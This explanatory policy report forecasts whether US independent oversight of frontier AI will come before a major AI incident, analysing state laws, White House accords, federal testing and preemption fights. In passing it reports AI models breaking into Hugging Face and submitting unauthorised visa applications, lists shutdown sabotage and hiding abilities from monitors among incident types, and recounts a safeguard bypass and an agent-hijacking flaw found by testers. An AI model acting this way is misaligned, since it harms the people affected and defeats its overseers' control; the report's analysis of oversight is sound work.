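# Will independent oversight of frontier AI come before a major AI incident?

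## What exactly is being forecast?

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at any given time. A single model can write software, work through a scientific problem and operate a computer for long stretches with little supervision. Only a handful of companies build them. SB 53, California's AI safety law enacted in September 2025, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and places heavier duties on developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* estimates that the law covers about five to eight companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft.

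Frontier AI companies mostly run their own safety tests, decide what the results mean and write the public account. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues that people outside a company have no reliable way to judge whether its safety claims are true. It proposes that third parties verify those claims, with deep access to information that the company does not publish.

The forecast is about whether independent oversight or a major AI incident will come first. Independent oversight means that governments require frontier developers to submit to checks by a body that the developers do not control and cannot dismiss. A major AI incident is a disaster in which an AI system is a main cause. By any given date, such as the end of 2028, oversight will have come first, the incident will have come first, or neither will have happened. The probabilities of these three outcomes add up to one, and the probability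 of "neither" can only fall as the date moves later.

The forecast is only about which comes first, independent oversight or a major AI incident. Oversight comes first even if Congress passes a weak law that fails to prevent a later disaster. If Congress passes a strict law a month after a disaster, and because of it, the incident came first.

### What makes an overseer independent

An overseer's independence depends on who appoints it, who pays it, what it may see and what it can order. Illinois is a good case for applying these tests. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that the state became the first in the US to require outside audits of frontier developers when Governor JB Pritzker signed a law on July 6, 2026.

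Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the developer picks its own auditor. It must retain one every year, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other. But nothing in the audit clause stops a company from swapping a demanding firm for a milder one twelve months later. (California's SB 813 is built on a different idea, private verification bodies that the government approves.)

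The developer also pays the auditor, though it is not allowed to tie the fee to the findings. Developer funding does not necessarily compromise an overseer. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, in the amended text of the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), charges large developers a share of the running costs of a new state office. Those developers do not choose the office's staff and face a penalty if they withhold the money, so its officials are in a stronger position than an auditor who can lose a client.

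The Illinois auditor gets all materials "reasonably necessary" for the job, including unredacted versions of whatever the company publishes. The company may forbid note-taking and copying and may require the auditor to read everything on its premises. It may also redact the auditor's report before publishing it and sending a copy to the state. The audit is narrow in scope, too, because the Act mainly requires a developer to write a safety framework and follow it. The auditor therefore largely checks whether the company has done what it said it would, rather than whether its models are safe.

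The auditor describes departures from the law and recommends improvements, but it cannot order anything. *Theories of Change for AI Auditing*, a paper from Apollo Research, which itself evaluates AI models, argues that such recommendations improve safety only if backed by regulatory authority. In Illinois, the attorney general has that authority and can sue a developer for breaking the law.

Illinois's audit requirement narrowly qualifies as independent oversight. A developer must have an auditor, though it can choose to replace one with another, and a public official can act on the audit's findings.

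### The oversight ladder

Independence comes in degrees, so a yes-or-no answer would hide most of what matters. The oversight ladder sorts arrangements into four levels by how much legal force backs the checking.

1. Voluntary outside audit. A company lets outsiders in and can stop doing so. If a developer agreed tomorrow to the kind of audit that AVERI campaigns for, it would stand here; AVERI is the nonprofit institute whose launch Kahn (2026), in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute*, reported. The Joint Commitment, the voluntary safety accord that six companies signed with President Trump in September 2026, reaches no higher.
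2. Audit required by law. Illinois is the example. A federal counterpart exists only as a proposal: the FRONTIER Act, which members of both parties introduced in the House in July 2026, would require independent audits nationally, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).
3. Government testing required by law. A statute that obliged developers to hand every new model to CAISI before release would qualify. CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is the Commerce Department body that tests AI models. The federal review that President Trump set up by executive order in June 2026 does not qualify, because companies may decline it.
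4. Government power to block a model. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill and not yet a law, would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a company to shut a model down.

A government can reach a higher level without the ones below it. The Kill Switch bill, for example, would create a power to block without requiring routine testing, and the Secretary could use that power only after determining that an incident on the bill's list had already occurred. The levels also don't measure how thorough a check is, and a very thorough voluntary audit could examine far more than a compulsory one done as a formality. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes a separate scale for thoroughness, called AI Assurance Levels, which would standardise what conclusions an audit can support.

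In June 2026 the Commerce Department placed export controls on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after a report that researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The controls applied only to foreign nationals, but Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone until the department lifted the controls later that month, as Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) recounts. The episode shows that Washington can take a model offline. It does not count as level four, because the department was using a trade power for a few weeks, and Congress has given no official the standing job of checking models and stopping unsafe ones.

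The answer depends as much on jurisdiction as on the level of oversight. If any state law counts, level-two oversight arrived in July 2026, before a major incident. From here on, "oversight first" without a further label means level two or higher, in US federal law or in an international agreement that the United States has joined. A stricter reading counts only levels three and four. State law and European law each need a separate answer.

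### Enacted, in force, enforced

A law can pass long before it is enforced. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports that Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December and signed the amendments in March 2026, and that it takes effect on January 1, 2027. The office that will run it got its first full-time employee in September 2026, according to Spangler's *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (2026). The state's attorney general announced a unit to enforce the law on November 17, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). The law will take effect about a year and a half after it passed, and the first penalty could come much later or never.

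The Illinois timetable is similar. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the law takes effect at the start of 2027 but that the audits begin only in 2028. California once considered a longer delay. According to a California Assembly committee analysis, a draft of SB 53 postponed mandatory audits until 2030 to give the young auditing industry time to grow. The final law dropped the audit requirement altogether.

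"Adopted" will mean enacted or formally agreed. This definition is partly for convenience, since a signature has a date and effective enforcement usually does not. It favors oversight in the forecast, because a law counts even if the legislature repeals it, or Congress overrides a state law, before any audit begins. Penalties can also be too small to matter. A first violation costs at most $1 million in New York or Illinois, which is 0.2 percent of revenue for the smallest company that either state classes as large.

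### How bad is "major"?

California's SB 53 set numerical thresholds for an AI disaster, and other states copied them. It defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. This defines a risk rather than an event, but the law treats harm from such a risk coming true as a "critical safety incident", which developers must report.

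New York's original bill covered "critical harm" to 100 or more people, according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. The California draft with the 2030 audits also used 100. New York later adopted California's final wording, which uses 50. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes that change. Neither statute gives a reason for choosing 50.

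The Kill Switch bill sets the bar far lower.

| Text | People | Money | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion in property damage or loss; a fall in the value of shares does not count | Single incident; weapons help, unsupervised attack or crime, or escape from control |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Same as California | Same as California | Same as California |
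| AI Kill Switch bill | At least 10 killed | At least $100 million in economic damage | Conduct that the developer or operator did not intend |

The bill's list also includes events that harm nobody: a model sabotaging an instruction to shut down, hiding its abilities or actions from a monitor, or pursuing a goal that nobody gave it. These count only if they happen outside structured testing. The list makes sense for a reporting duty, because officials want to hear about trouble early, but it is too broad to define a major incident. A bad coach crash can kill ten people, and an ordinary software failure at a large company can cost $100 million.

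In this report, a major AI incident is a single event in which an AI system is a main cause of the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in property damage. These figures come from the state statutes. "Main cause" is stricter than the statutes' "materially contribute", but the definition is broader in that it covers any AI system and any kind of failure. Like the statutes, it excludes lawful activity by the federal government, and it extends that exclusion to other governments.

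Under that last exclusion, a military strike that an AI system had helped to aim at the wrong building could kill hundreds of people and not count. The threshold also misses harm that builds up slowly. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes that auditors look at addiction and the encouragement of self-harm, according to Altiorem's summary, *Frontier AI auditing*. Chatbots could contribute to many deaths of that kind without any single event meeting the threshold. Other cases might be disputed. If a terrorist group released a pathogen after long conversations with a model, investigators might argue for years over whether the model was a main cause or had only made the attack easier. The definition also deliberately excludes near misses, such as the July 2026 break-in at the AI company Hugging Face by OpenAI models under test, described in *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*.

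### One history, several winners

A hypothetical case shows how much the answer depends on these definitions. In May 2027, an AI agent that maintains software for a hospital chain deletes the wrong systems. Fourteen patients die, and the losses come to $300 million. In October 2027, Congress enacts a law that requires outside audits of frontier developers from January 2029. In June 2028, a model escapes its operator's control and wrecks $2 billion worth of industrial equipment. The audits start on schedule, and nothing else of note happens by the end of 2029.

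| What counts as oversight | What counts as an incident | Result at the end of 2029 |
|---|---|---|
| Federal audit law enacted | More than 50 people or $1 billion | Oversight first (October 2027, before June 2028) |
| Federal audits in force | More than 50 people or $1 billion | Incident first (June 2028, before January 2029) |
| Federal audit law enacted | At least 10 deaths or $100 million | Incident first (May 2027, before October 2027) |
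| Federal power to block a model | Either threshold | Incident first (the power never arrives) |
| Any state audit law enacted | Either threshold | Oversight first (Illinois, July 2026) |

Two forecasters could agree on every date in that history and still report opposite results. Resolution criteria are the written rules that settle such disputes, and the rest of this report uses the ones in the top row of the table.

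## What independent oversight do US developers already face?

As of December 2026, no federal law requires AI developers to let outsiders check their models. Six companies have signed a national pledge, and federal staff test some models with the developers' consent. A few states have passed laws, but only Illinois clearly requires an outside audit. Most of this dates from the second half of 2026, and several of the most important parts have not started.

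### The Joint Commitment

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI signed a short accord at the White House, as Mascellino reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). The White House's December statement lists SpaceX, another Musk company, instead of xAI. The accord is called both the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the term Trump has ordered federal agencies to use for AI. Microsoft, which California's safety law probably covers, is not among the six companies.

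The signatories agreed that frontier developers should have four layers of control:

- Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developer intends) during training and deployment. These cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should stop models from breaking into computer systems.
- An internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds.
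- An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from everyone above and makes sure the company acts on them.

Only the auditor comes from outside the company. The committee's directors may be independent of management, but they sit on the company's board.

The accord carries no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding", but Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, found no mechanism to enforce it. A company that broke its commitments would risk the president's anger and some bad press. The Federal Trade Commission can act against firms that deceive the public, and breaking a public pledge might count as deception. But when Trump listed the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI, he named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA, and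 left out the commission.

For two months the promises had no dates either. On December 3 the companies met the White House's AI task force and agreed on deadlines, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). By December 31, 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for its technical controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards. The commitment on board review is weaker, as each company "will aim to" have its board committee meet by January 31 to review compliance, according to the White House wording quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

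The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. An auditor who starts on December 31 may begin a month before there are standards for the company to meet, and a board committee that sits in January may have no audit findings to read. Compliance with the January deadlines can show that companies have set up the oversight process, but not that a model is safe.

### Who audits, and who pays

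Under the accord, each company picks and pays its own auditor. Illinois lets developers do the same, but its Act limits the financial ties between developer and auditor. The accord has no comparable limit. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that it also leaves open who is qualified to do the work, what independence requires and how to handle conflicts of interest.

Desai describes how this could go wrong. A developer hires a firm that helped design the controls under review, the two agree on a narrow scope, and the firm issues a favorable report. Customers then read the report as an endorsement of the whole system. The developer would have kept its promise just as much as a rival that had paid for a deep and hostile examination.

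Desai runs Schellman, a company that sells accredited AI audits, and strict entry requirements would keep out cheaper competitors. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary by another professional auditor, openly acknowledges this interest. It argues that a credible audit market protects both the public and careful auditors, who could otherwise be undercut by careless ones. This self-interest is a reason to be wary of the particular credentials these firms favor, but it doesn't reduce the gap in the accord.

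Deciding who should qualify is hard. Desai notes that technical evaluators understand how models behave and how attackers exploit them, while assurance professionals know how to test governance and evidence, but neither background qualifies someone to assess everything. A firm that is skilled at checking whether a company follows its written procedures may not be able to tell whether a model could help someone make a pathogen.

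### The Super Intelligence Force

The task force that agreed on the dates is two months old. Trump announced it on October 4, 2026, and chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead it, according to an Associated Press report in Fortune, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Its stated purpose is to keep the United States ahead in AI. Trump did not say what powers it would have, according to The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026).

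The task force's first action was to tell companies to report and immediately fix any rogue behavior by their products, after an Anthropic model under test had submitted visa applications. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) described this as a rare attempt by the administration to exert more power over AI firms. The task force's leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate late reports, weak fixes or attempts to avoid blame (Stan, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, 2026). These warnings resemble a regulator's, but Congress has not backed the task force with a statute, as it does for regulators.

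At its first official meeting, on October 15, the White House's AI task force adopted a charter and began a 120-day period, ending in mid-February 2027, to work out how the government should handle AI. It also commissioned a report from the President's Council of Advisers on Science and Technology, and one of the report's three subjects is "model control and accountability" (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). According to the White House, the task force did not discuss new laws or rules at the meeting.

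Two parts of the task force's work could matter for oversight. Clayton and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, run a working group on the accord. Emil Michael, a defense undersecretary, is to build a system through which companies would warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (tricks that get around a model's safeguards). The developers do not appoint these officials and cannot dismiss them, so the task force is more independent than any auditor the companies will hire. However, nobody from the task force inspects the companies, and an incident report contains only what the developer noticed and chose to pass on.

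### Federal testing before release

The administration also has a framework for reviewing models before release. It goes back to the Executive Office of the President's *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order of June 2. The order provides for a clearinghouse for AI cybersecurity and for classified benchmarks, which were to measure how well US-made frontier models can hack critical software and systems. In August the White House showed an outline of the framework to a handful of companies.

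US developers can voluntarily submit their models to the government for testing, and Trump reportedly wants them to do so 30 days before release. Very little about the process is public. When officials invited AI companies to review the framework, they had not published how a company submits a model, how the government tests it or what recommendations might follow, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House invites AI companies to review its new AI safety framework* (2026).

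In September, 28 organizations, including the conservative advocacy group Americans for Prosperity and the progressive group Public Citizen, asked the president to release the text of the White House AI framework (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). They accept that national security may justify withholding some portions. They argue that publishing the rest would serve both accountability and competition, because rules known only to the largest labs could entrench those labs and leave smaller and open-source developers unsure what the rules are. They also argue that Congress cannot sensibly write a federal review into law without seeing the one that exists. The nonprofit Protect Democracy has sued in federal court to enforce a Freedom of Information Act request for the framework, as LaCasse reported in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through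 2026 midterms and beyond*.

The secrecy makes the framework hard to judge. It could involve weeks of demanding tests by government hackers, or just a form and a phone call. Either way, it is at level one of the oversight ladder.

Informal government pressure probably makes developers cooperate even though submitting a model is officially voluntary. In June, the US government imposed export controls on Anthropic's models, and SiliconANGLE reports that the White House also told OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6. Developers will remember both cases when deciding whether to submit their next models. But this pressure follows no published standard, and it lasts only as long as the people in office choose to apply it.

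CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center, began as the US AI Safety Institute. In August 2024 it announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to major new models before and after their release. The department renamed it in June 2025 and refocused it on national security risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons.

In September 2025 OpenAI said that testing by CAISI's staff had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. An attacker who combined the flaws with a method of hijacking the AI could take over the computer systems the agent was using in that session. The attack worked about half the time. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day.

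CAISI passes most of the tests of independence. The government appoints and pays its staff, and they found real flaws that OpenAI had missed. But CAISI can't compel developers to give it models or fix the flaws it finds. If it finds something alarming, it can only tell the developer and other officials. OpenAI fixed its agent quickly because it wanted a secure product. If fixing a flaw would instead delay a major release by three months, CAISI would depend on the company's goodwill.

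### What the states require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework describing how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the measures against them. When they release a new frontier model, they must also disclose how far outside evaluators were involved. Neither rule requires a developer to hire a third party, so a company could comply by stating that it relies mainly on its own staff.

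SB 53 might do more than that, because a developer must follow the framework it publishes, and California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation. If a signatory of the Joint Commitment wrote its new outside auditor into that framework, its moral promise would become a legal obligation. The company could still remove the auditor later if it published the change and gave a reason.

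New York's RAISE Act takes the same approach to outside checking as California's law, and neither reaches level two. Staff at the Act's new state office will read what developers file, which makes the office a real public overseer, though a tiny one. The Act does not require developers to let in an auditor or to give the office models to test.

California went further in September 2026, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed two more bills. Under SB 813, the state's Government Operations Agency must designate by January 1, 2028, independent verification organizations, private bodies that will assess the risks of new frontier models. AB 1405 requires the same agency to set up a registry of AI auditors by January 1, 2029, and is meant to keep unregistered firms from "offering, selling, or conducting a covered AI audit" (quoted in LaCasse).

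Together the bills address Desai's complaint that anybody can call themselves an AI auditor. Under SB 813, a public agency decides which organizations are fit to assess a model, so a developer can't just hire a friendly consultancy. But approval doesn't remove the incentive to be lenient. Before the 2008 financial crisis, officially recognized credit rating agencies gave high ratings to bad mortgage securities, and the issuers of those securities chose and paid the agencies. The same could happen here if developers can choose among the approved organizations, unless the state is willing to revoke a lax one's approval.

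SB 813 belongs at level two only if developers must submit their models to the organizations that the agency designates. The bill started in 2025 as a voluntary scheme that offered participating developers some protection from lawsuits. The duty that LaCasse describes is the agency's duty to designate the organizations. AB 1405 doesn't require any audits, so it has no place on the ladder, but it could make the audits that other laws require more useful.

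The Joint Commitment's auditors should be at work from January 2027, and Illinois's compulsory audits begin in 2028, but California's registry may not open until 2029. For about two years, developers will be hiring auditors with almost no rules about who can be one. Federal attempts at preemption could also displace any of the state laws.

### How independent are today's evaluators?

METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, has had about as much access to a frontier developer as any outsider. Anthropic gave it internal data for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published that November. METR estimated that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, and judged that most of the speed-up likely comes from AI helping with the research. This matters for safety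 because a developer whose models help build their successors faster may have less time to notice that something is going wrong.

METR was willing to criticize its host. In a separate review, also in November, it concluded that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration.

But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers speed up. METR had seen the material, so the redactions did not weaken its own conclusions, but its readers have to take the central finding largely on trust. Anthropic's reason is a serious one, particularly for anyone worried about a race between labs. However, the company with the most to lose from embarrassing evidence also decided which evidence was too dangerous to publish, and METR had no official to appeal to.

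METR does well on some tests of independence and badly on others. Its policy has been to take no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though it has accepted free model access and computing credits. It saw a great deal, but Anthropic chose to let it in and can decline next time. METR also had no power to make the company do anything. Five days after the assessment, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had reached its own policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress, but it based this on what it expected of future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. Outsiders cannot tell whether METR's report had any influence on this.

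A compulsory audit like Illinois's would fix only part of this. Anthropic would have to let *some* auditor in every year, but it could still redact the report, including the copy that goes to the state. An evaluator would be in a much stronger position if its unredacted findings went straight to a government office, and the public version could still omit the dangerous details.

### First step or substitute?

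The people who signed the Joint Commitment disagree about what it is for. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while David Sacks, an adviser to Trump on AI, treated the work as finished. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta also called it a start. The text is compatible with that view, since it states that turning the measures into laws or regulations may eventually make sense.

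Supporters of voluntary audits can point to their speed. Six companies are due to have auditors under contract three months after the accord's signing ceremony, while in Illinois the first audit comes about eighteen months after signature. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (2026), Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, calls the accord a positive step in many ways and sees it as a path toward a standard for self-regulation.

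The better argument is that these audits will build capacity. Few people know how to audit a frontier developer, which is why the early draft of SB 53 would have put off its audits until 2030. Having six large developers as customers at once will give auditors experience, expose bad methods and give legislators something to copy. That would weaken one of the more credible arguments for delaying oversight.

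Critics reply that the accord mainly serves to make a law look unnecessary. Trump opposes federal legislation and told reporters that AI firms should police themselves. Duball describes the accord as a stopgap. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told NPR that the only way to reduce the risks is through "robust legal liability, regulation" and a change in the race between developers. Weak audits could also do harm. If the first reports are narrow and favorable, a senator who would rather not vote on the issue can cite them as proof that the system works.

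Earlier pledges give the critics some support. The voluntary commitments that the Biden White House obtained from seven AI companies in July 2023 included internal and external security testing of models before release. More than three years later, no federal law requires such testing. The pledge may not have caused the delay, since Congress has also failed to pass many technology laws where no pledge existed. But the delay suggests that voluntary commitments do not become binding on their own.

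The accord's effect depends largely on what the auditors are allowed to publish. If they report what they examined, what they could not see and what they found wrong, the accord will probably make a law easier to write and harder to oppose. If the public gets only six press releases, the accord will mostly have given the companies more time. The arrangements described below are current as of early December 2026.

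| Arrangement | Who checks | Can the developer decline? | Timing | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint Commitment | Auditor that the company hires | Yes | Hire by December 31, 2026; no date for finishing | One |
| Super Intelligence Force's incident reports | No outside check; companies report | Powers unstated | Reporting system planned | None |
| August 2026 framework | Federal government | Yes | Outline shown to companies in August 2026 | One |
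| CAISI testing | Federal government | Yes | Agreements since 2024 | One |
| METR at Anthropic | Nonprofit evaluator | Yes | Assessment published November 2026 | One |
| California SB 53 | Nobody that the law requires | Yes, if it discloses this | In force since January 2026 | None |
| New York RAISE Act | State office reads filings; no required auditor | Not the filings; yes for outside evaluators | In force from January 1, 2027 | None |
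| Illinois Act | Auditor that the company hires | No | Audits from 2028 | Two |
| California SB 813 | Private bodies that the state approves | Depends on whether submission is compulsory | By January 1, 2028 | One or two |
| California AB 1405 | Registers auditors; orders no audits | Does not apply | By January 1, 2029 | None |

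## What did the fights over state AI laws show?

Preemption occurs when federal law displaces state law. A federal floor lets states set stricter rules, which a federal ceiling forbids. Since May 2025, Republicans in Congress and the White House have repeatedly tried to stop states from regulating AI, but none of these attempts has become a statute. If the first attempt had succeeded, nobody could enforce Illinois's audit law today. It is less clear whether the people who kept defeating preemption would also vote for federal oversight.

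### The ten-year moratorium

On May 13, 2025, the House Energy and Commerce Committee approved a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state and local AI laws, as part of the budget package that President Trump called the One Big Beautiful Bill. Section 43201(c), as quoted by the Center for American Progress, covered "any law or regulation regulating artificial intelligence models", AI systems or automated decision systems. The clause applied to facial recognition as well as chatbots, and to state rules on hiring, housing and government benefits, according to the Washington Examiner's *State-level AI regulation would be blocked by House-passed Trump agenda bill provision*. The House passed the package 215 to 214.

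States could still have passed AI laws under the moratorium, but the Senate Commerce Committee's *Summary of AI Moratorium Provisions and Impacts on State Laws* said they were unlikely to pass laws they could not enforce. Congress offered no federal rules in exchange. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the Illinois audits would have been unenforceable until mid-2035.

Supporters of a ban on state AI laws argued that a national market needs one set of rules. Senator Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican, told Fortune (2025) that AI "doesn't understand state borders" and that the country could not have a patchwork of 50 states' laws. Moreno also doubted that the ban would get through Senate procedure. A budget reconciliation bill needs only a simple majority in the Senate, but the Byrd Rule lets senators strike provisions that have little to do with the budget, and a ban on state laws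 has no obvious effect on it.

Ted Cruz of Texas, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, got around this in the Senate text of June 5 by making the moratorium a condition for receiving funds from the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD) program, which pays for internet connections in places that lack them. Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'* puts the newly appropriated money at $500 million, but opponents warned that a state that regulated AI could lose its share of the program's full $42 billion. According to Axios' *How advocates killed the AI moratorium* (2025), Cruz's fix backfired because these warnings led to closer scrutiny from the Senate parliamentarian, who advises on whether a provision breaks the Byrd Rule.

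### Who broke with whom

The moratorium split the Republicans. Trump's technology advisers Michael Kratsios and David Sacks supported it, and it was the top priority of large technology companies including Microsoft and Meta, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025). Republican governors such as Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas opposed it, as did Republican senators who thought their own states had AI laws worth keeping. *Federal AI power grab could end state protections for kids and workers* (Cochrane, 2025), an op-ed for Fox News, attacked the plan from the right. Consumer groups, unions, civil rights groups, religious organizations, state attorneys general and a group of parents whose children had died because of online harms also opposed it.

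Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee was the most vocal Republican opponent in the Senate, but she and Cruz agreed on a version that cut the moratorium from ten years to five and exempted certain state laws, according to Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium, For Now*. Advocates attacked what they called a loophole in the exemptions. Within about a day, Blackburn dropped the deal and joined Democrats Maria Cantwell and Ed Markey and Republican Susan Collins in sponsoring an amendment to delete the moratorium.

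In a statement carried by Tech Policy Press' *US Senate Drops Proposed Moratorium on State AI Laws in Budget Vote*, Blackburn said states had to stay free to protect their citizens until Congress passed preemptive laws of its own, such as the Kids Online Safety Act and a privacy framework. She objected to preempting state laws with nothing to replace them, so she could still accept preemption in exchange for federal protections.

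The Senate adopted the amendment by 99 votes to 1 early on July 1, 2025. Only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted to keep the moratorium.

The 99 included Cruz, who urged the chamber to take the clause out once the deal had collapsed, yet people have quoted that number ever since as though 99 senators wanted states to regulate AI. Cruz also insisted that the five-year version could have "passed easily" if Blackburn had not backed out, and that Trump had called it a terrific agreement, as WCCB Charlotte's *Senate strikes AI provision from GOP bill after uproar from the states* reports. Cruz's deal had just failed, so he is not the best judge of its chances. Still, a compromise that might well have passed fell through because one senator changed her mind, and the final count doesn't show this.

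When the senators voted in July 2025, no state had a frontier safety law in force. Most of the public argument was about children, artists, consumers and broadband grants, so the senators were not voting on audits or catastrophic risk either.

### The defense bill

Cruz's side tried again in November 2025. Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, said Republican leaders wanted to put a ban on state AI laws into the National Defense Authorization Act (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). Congress passes this act every year, and legislators often add unrelated measures to it because few members will vote against the whole bill. Trump endorsed the idea on social media, demanding "one Federal Standard" and warning that China would otherwise catch up.

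Brian Schatz, a Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, called the proposal a poison pill. More than 260 state legislators had already condemned the first moratorium as "reckless". Jonathan Walter of the Leadership Conference's Center for Civil Rights and Technology said the proposal had nothing to do with defense and that neither Senate Majority Leader John Thune nor House Speaker Mike Johnson was campaigning for it.

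Republicans held both chambers but could not agree on the ban, and Congress left it out of the final act. This defeat is in some ways more informative than the 99 to 1 vote, because opponents could not rely on the Byrd Rule and the president had publicly asked for the ban.

### The executive order

Trump then tried to do part of the job alone. The order of December 11, 2025, published in the Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), calls for a "minimally burdensome" national standard. It gave several parts of the government work to do until Congress passes one:

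- The attorney general had 30 days to create an AI Litigation Task Force, whose only responsibility is to challenge state AI laws in court.
- The Commerce Department had 90 days to list "onerous" state laws. States on the list would lose access to BEAD money left over after the building of networks, as far as federal law allows.
- The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) was to consider a national reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws.
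- The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was to explain when a state law that makes a model alter "truthful outputs" conflicts with the federal ban on deceptive business practices.
- Two of Trump's advisers were to draft a bill for Congress.

The draft bill was to leave alone state laws on child safety, most data center matters, and how state governments buy and use AI. The child-safety exemption probably reflects what had happened with Blackburn. Frontier safety laws got no exemption. The exemptions bind only the advisers who draft the legislation, so the task force could still, at least on paper, sue over a child-safety law.

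Alan Butler, who runs the privacy and civil liberties group Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), responded within days that "the president does not have the authority to 'eliminate' state laws". An executive order directs federal officials and does not bind a state. To get a state law struck down, the administration has to persuade a court that the law conflicts with the Constitution or an existing act of Congress.

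The federal effort to override state AI laws has not got far. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reviews the year's results. In March 2026 the White House published its recommendations for legislation. In July the FTC voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on a proposed policy statement. Under the proposal, federal law would implicitly preempt laws like Colorado's AI Act where the two conflict. EPIC replied that the FTC cannot preempt state law at all. In late November it was still unclear whether the task force or the FTC's theory would produce a court ruling before Congress wrote a statute.

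Colorado is the only state where the pressure may have worked, and it replaced its law before any court had ruled. Its 2024 AI Act targeted algorithmic discrimination. Trump criticized the act directly in his order, and both xAI and the Justice Department sued. On May 14, 2026, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement built around notices to consumers. EPIC complained that the new law removed many safety and testing requirements. The lawsuits can't fully explain the change, because Colorado's legislature had already postponed the original act in 2025 under pressure from businesses.

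The states with frontier safety laws did not back down, and New York, Illinois and California all enacted new measures in 2026. The FTC's theory fits these laws poorly, because an outside audit does not force a developer to change what its model tells users. The FCC's disclosure standard would be a closer match for laws that require companies to publish safety frameworks, but it is far from clear that the commission has any power over AI models.

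### The price of preemption goes up

By mid-2026, supporters of preemption had started to offer something in exchange for it. On June 4, Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. Obernolte had supported the 2025 moratorium, then spent months looking for a Democratic partner. Trahan had favored more oversight of AI, and credited the change of heart to the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model, announced that April. In a joint op-ed, quoted in DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), the two argued for national uniformity and said that such a policy would last only if both parties wrote it.

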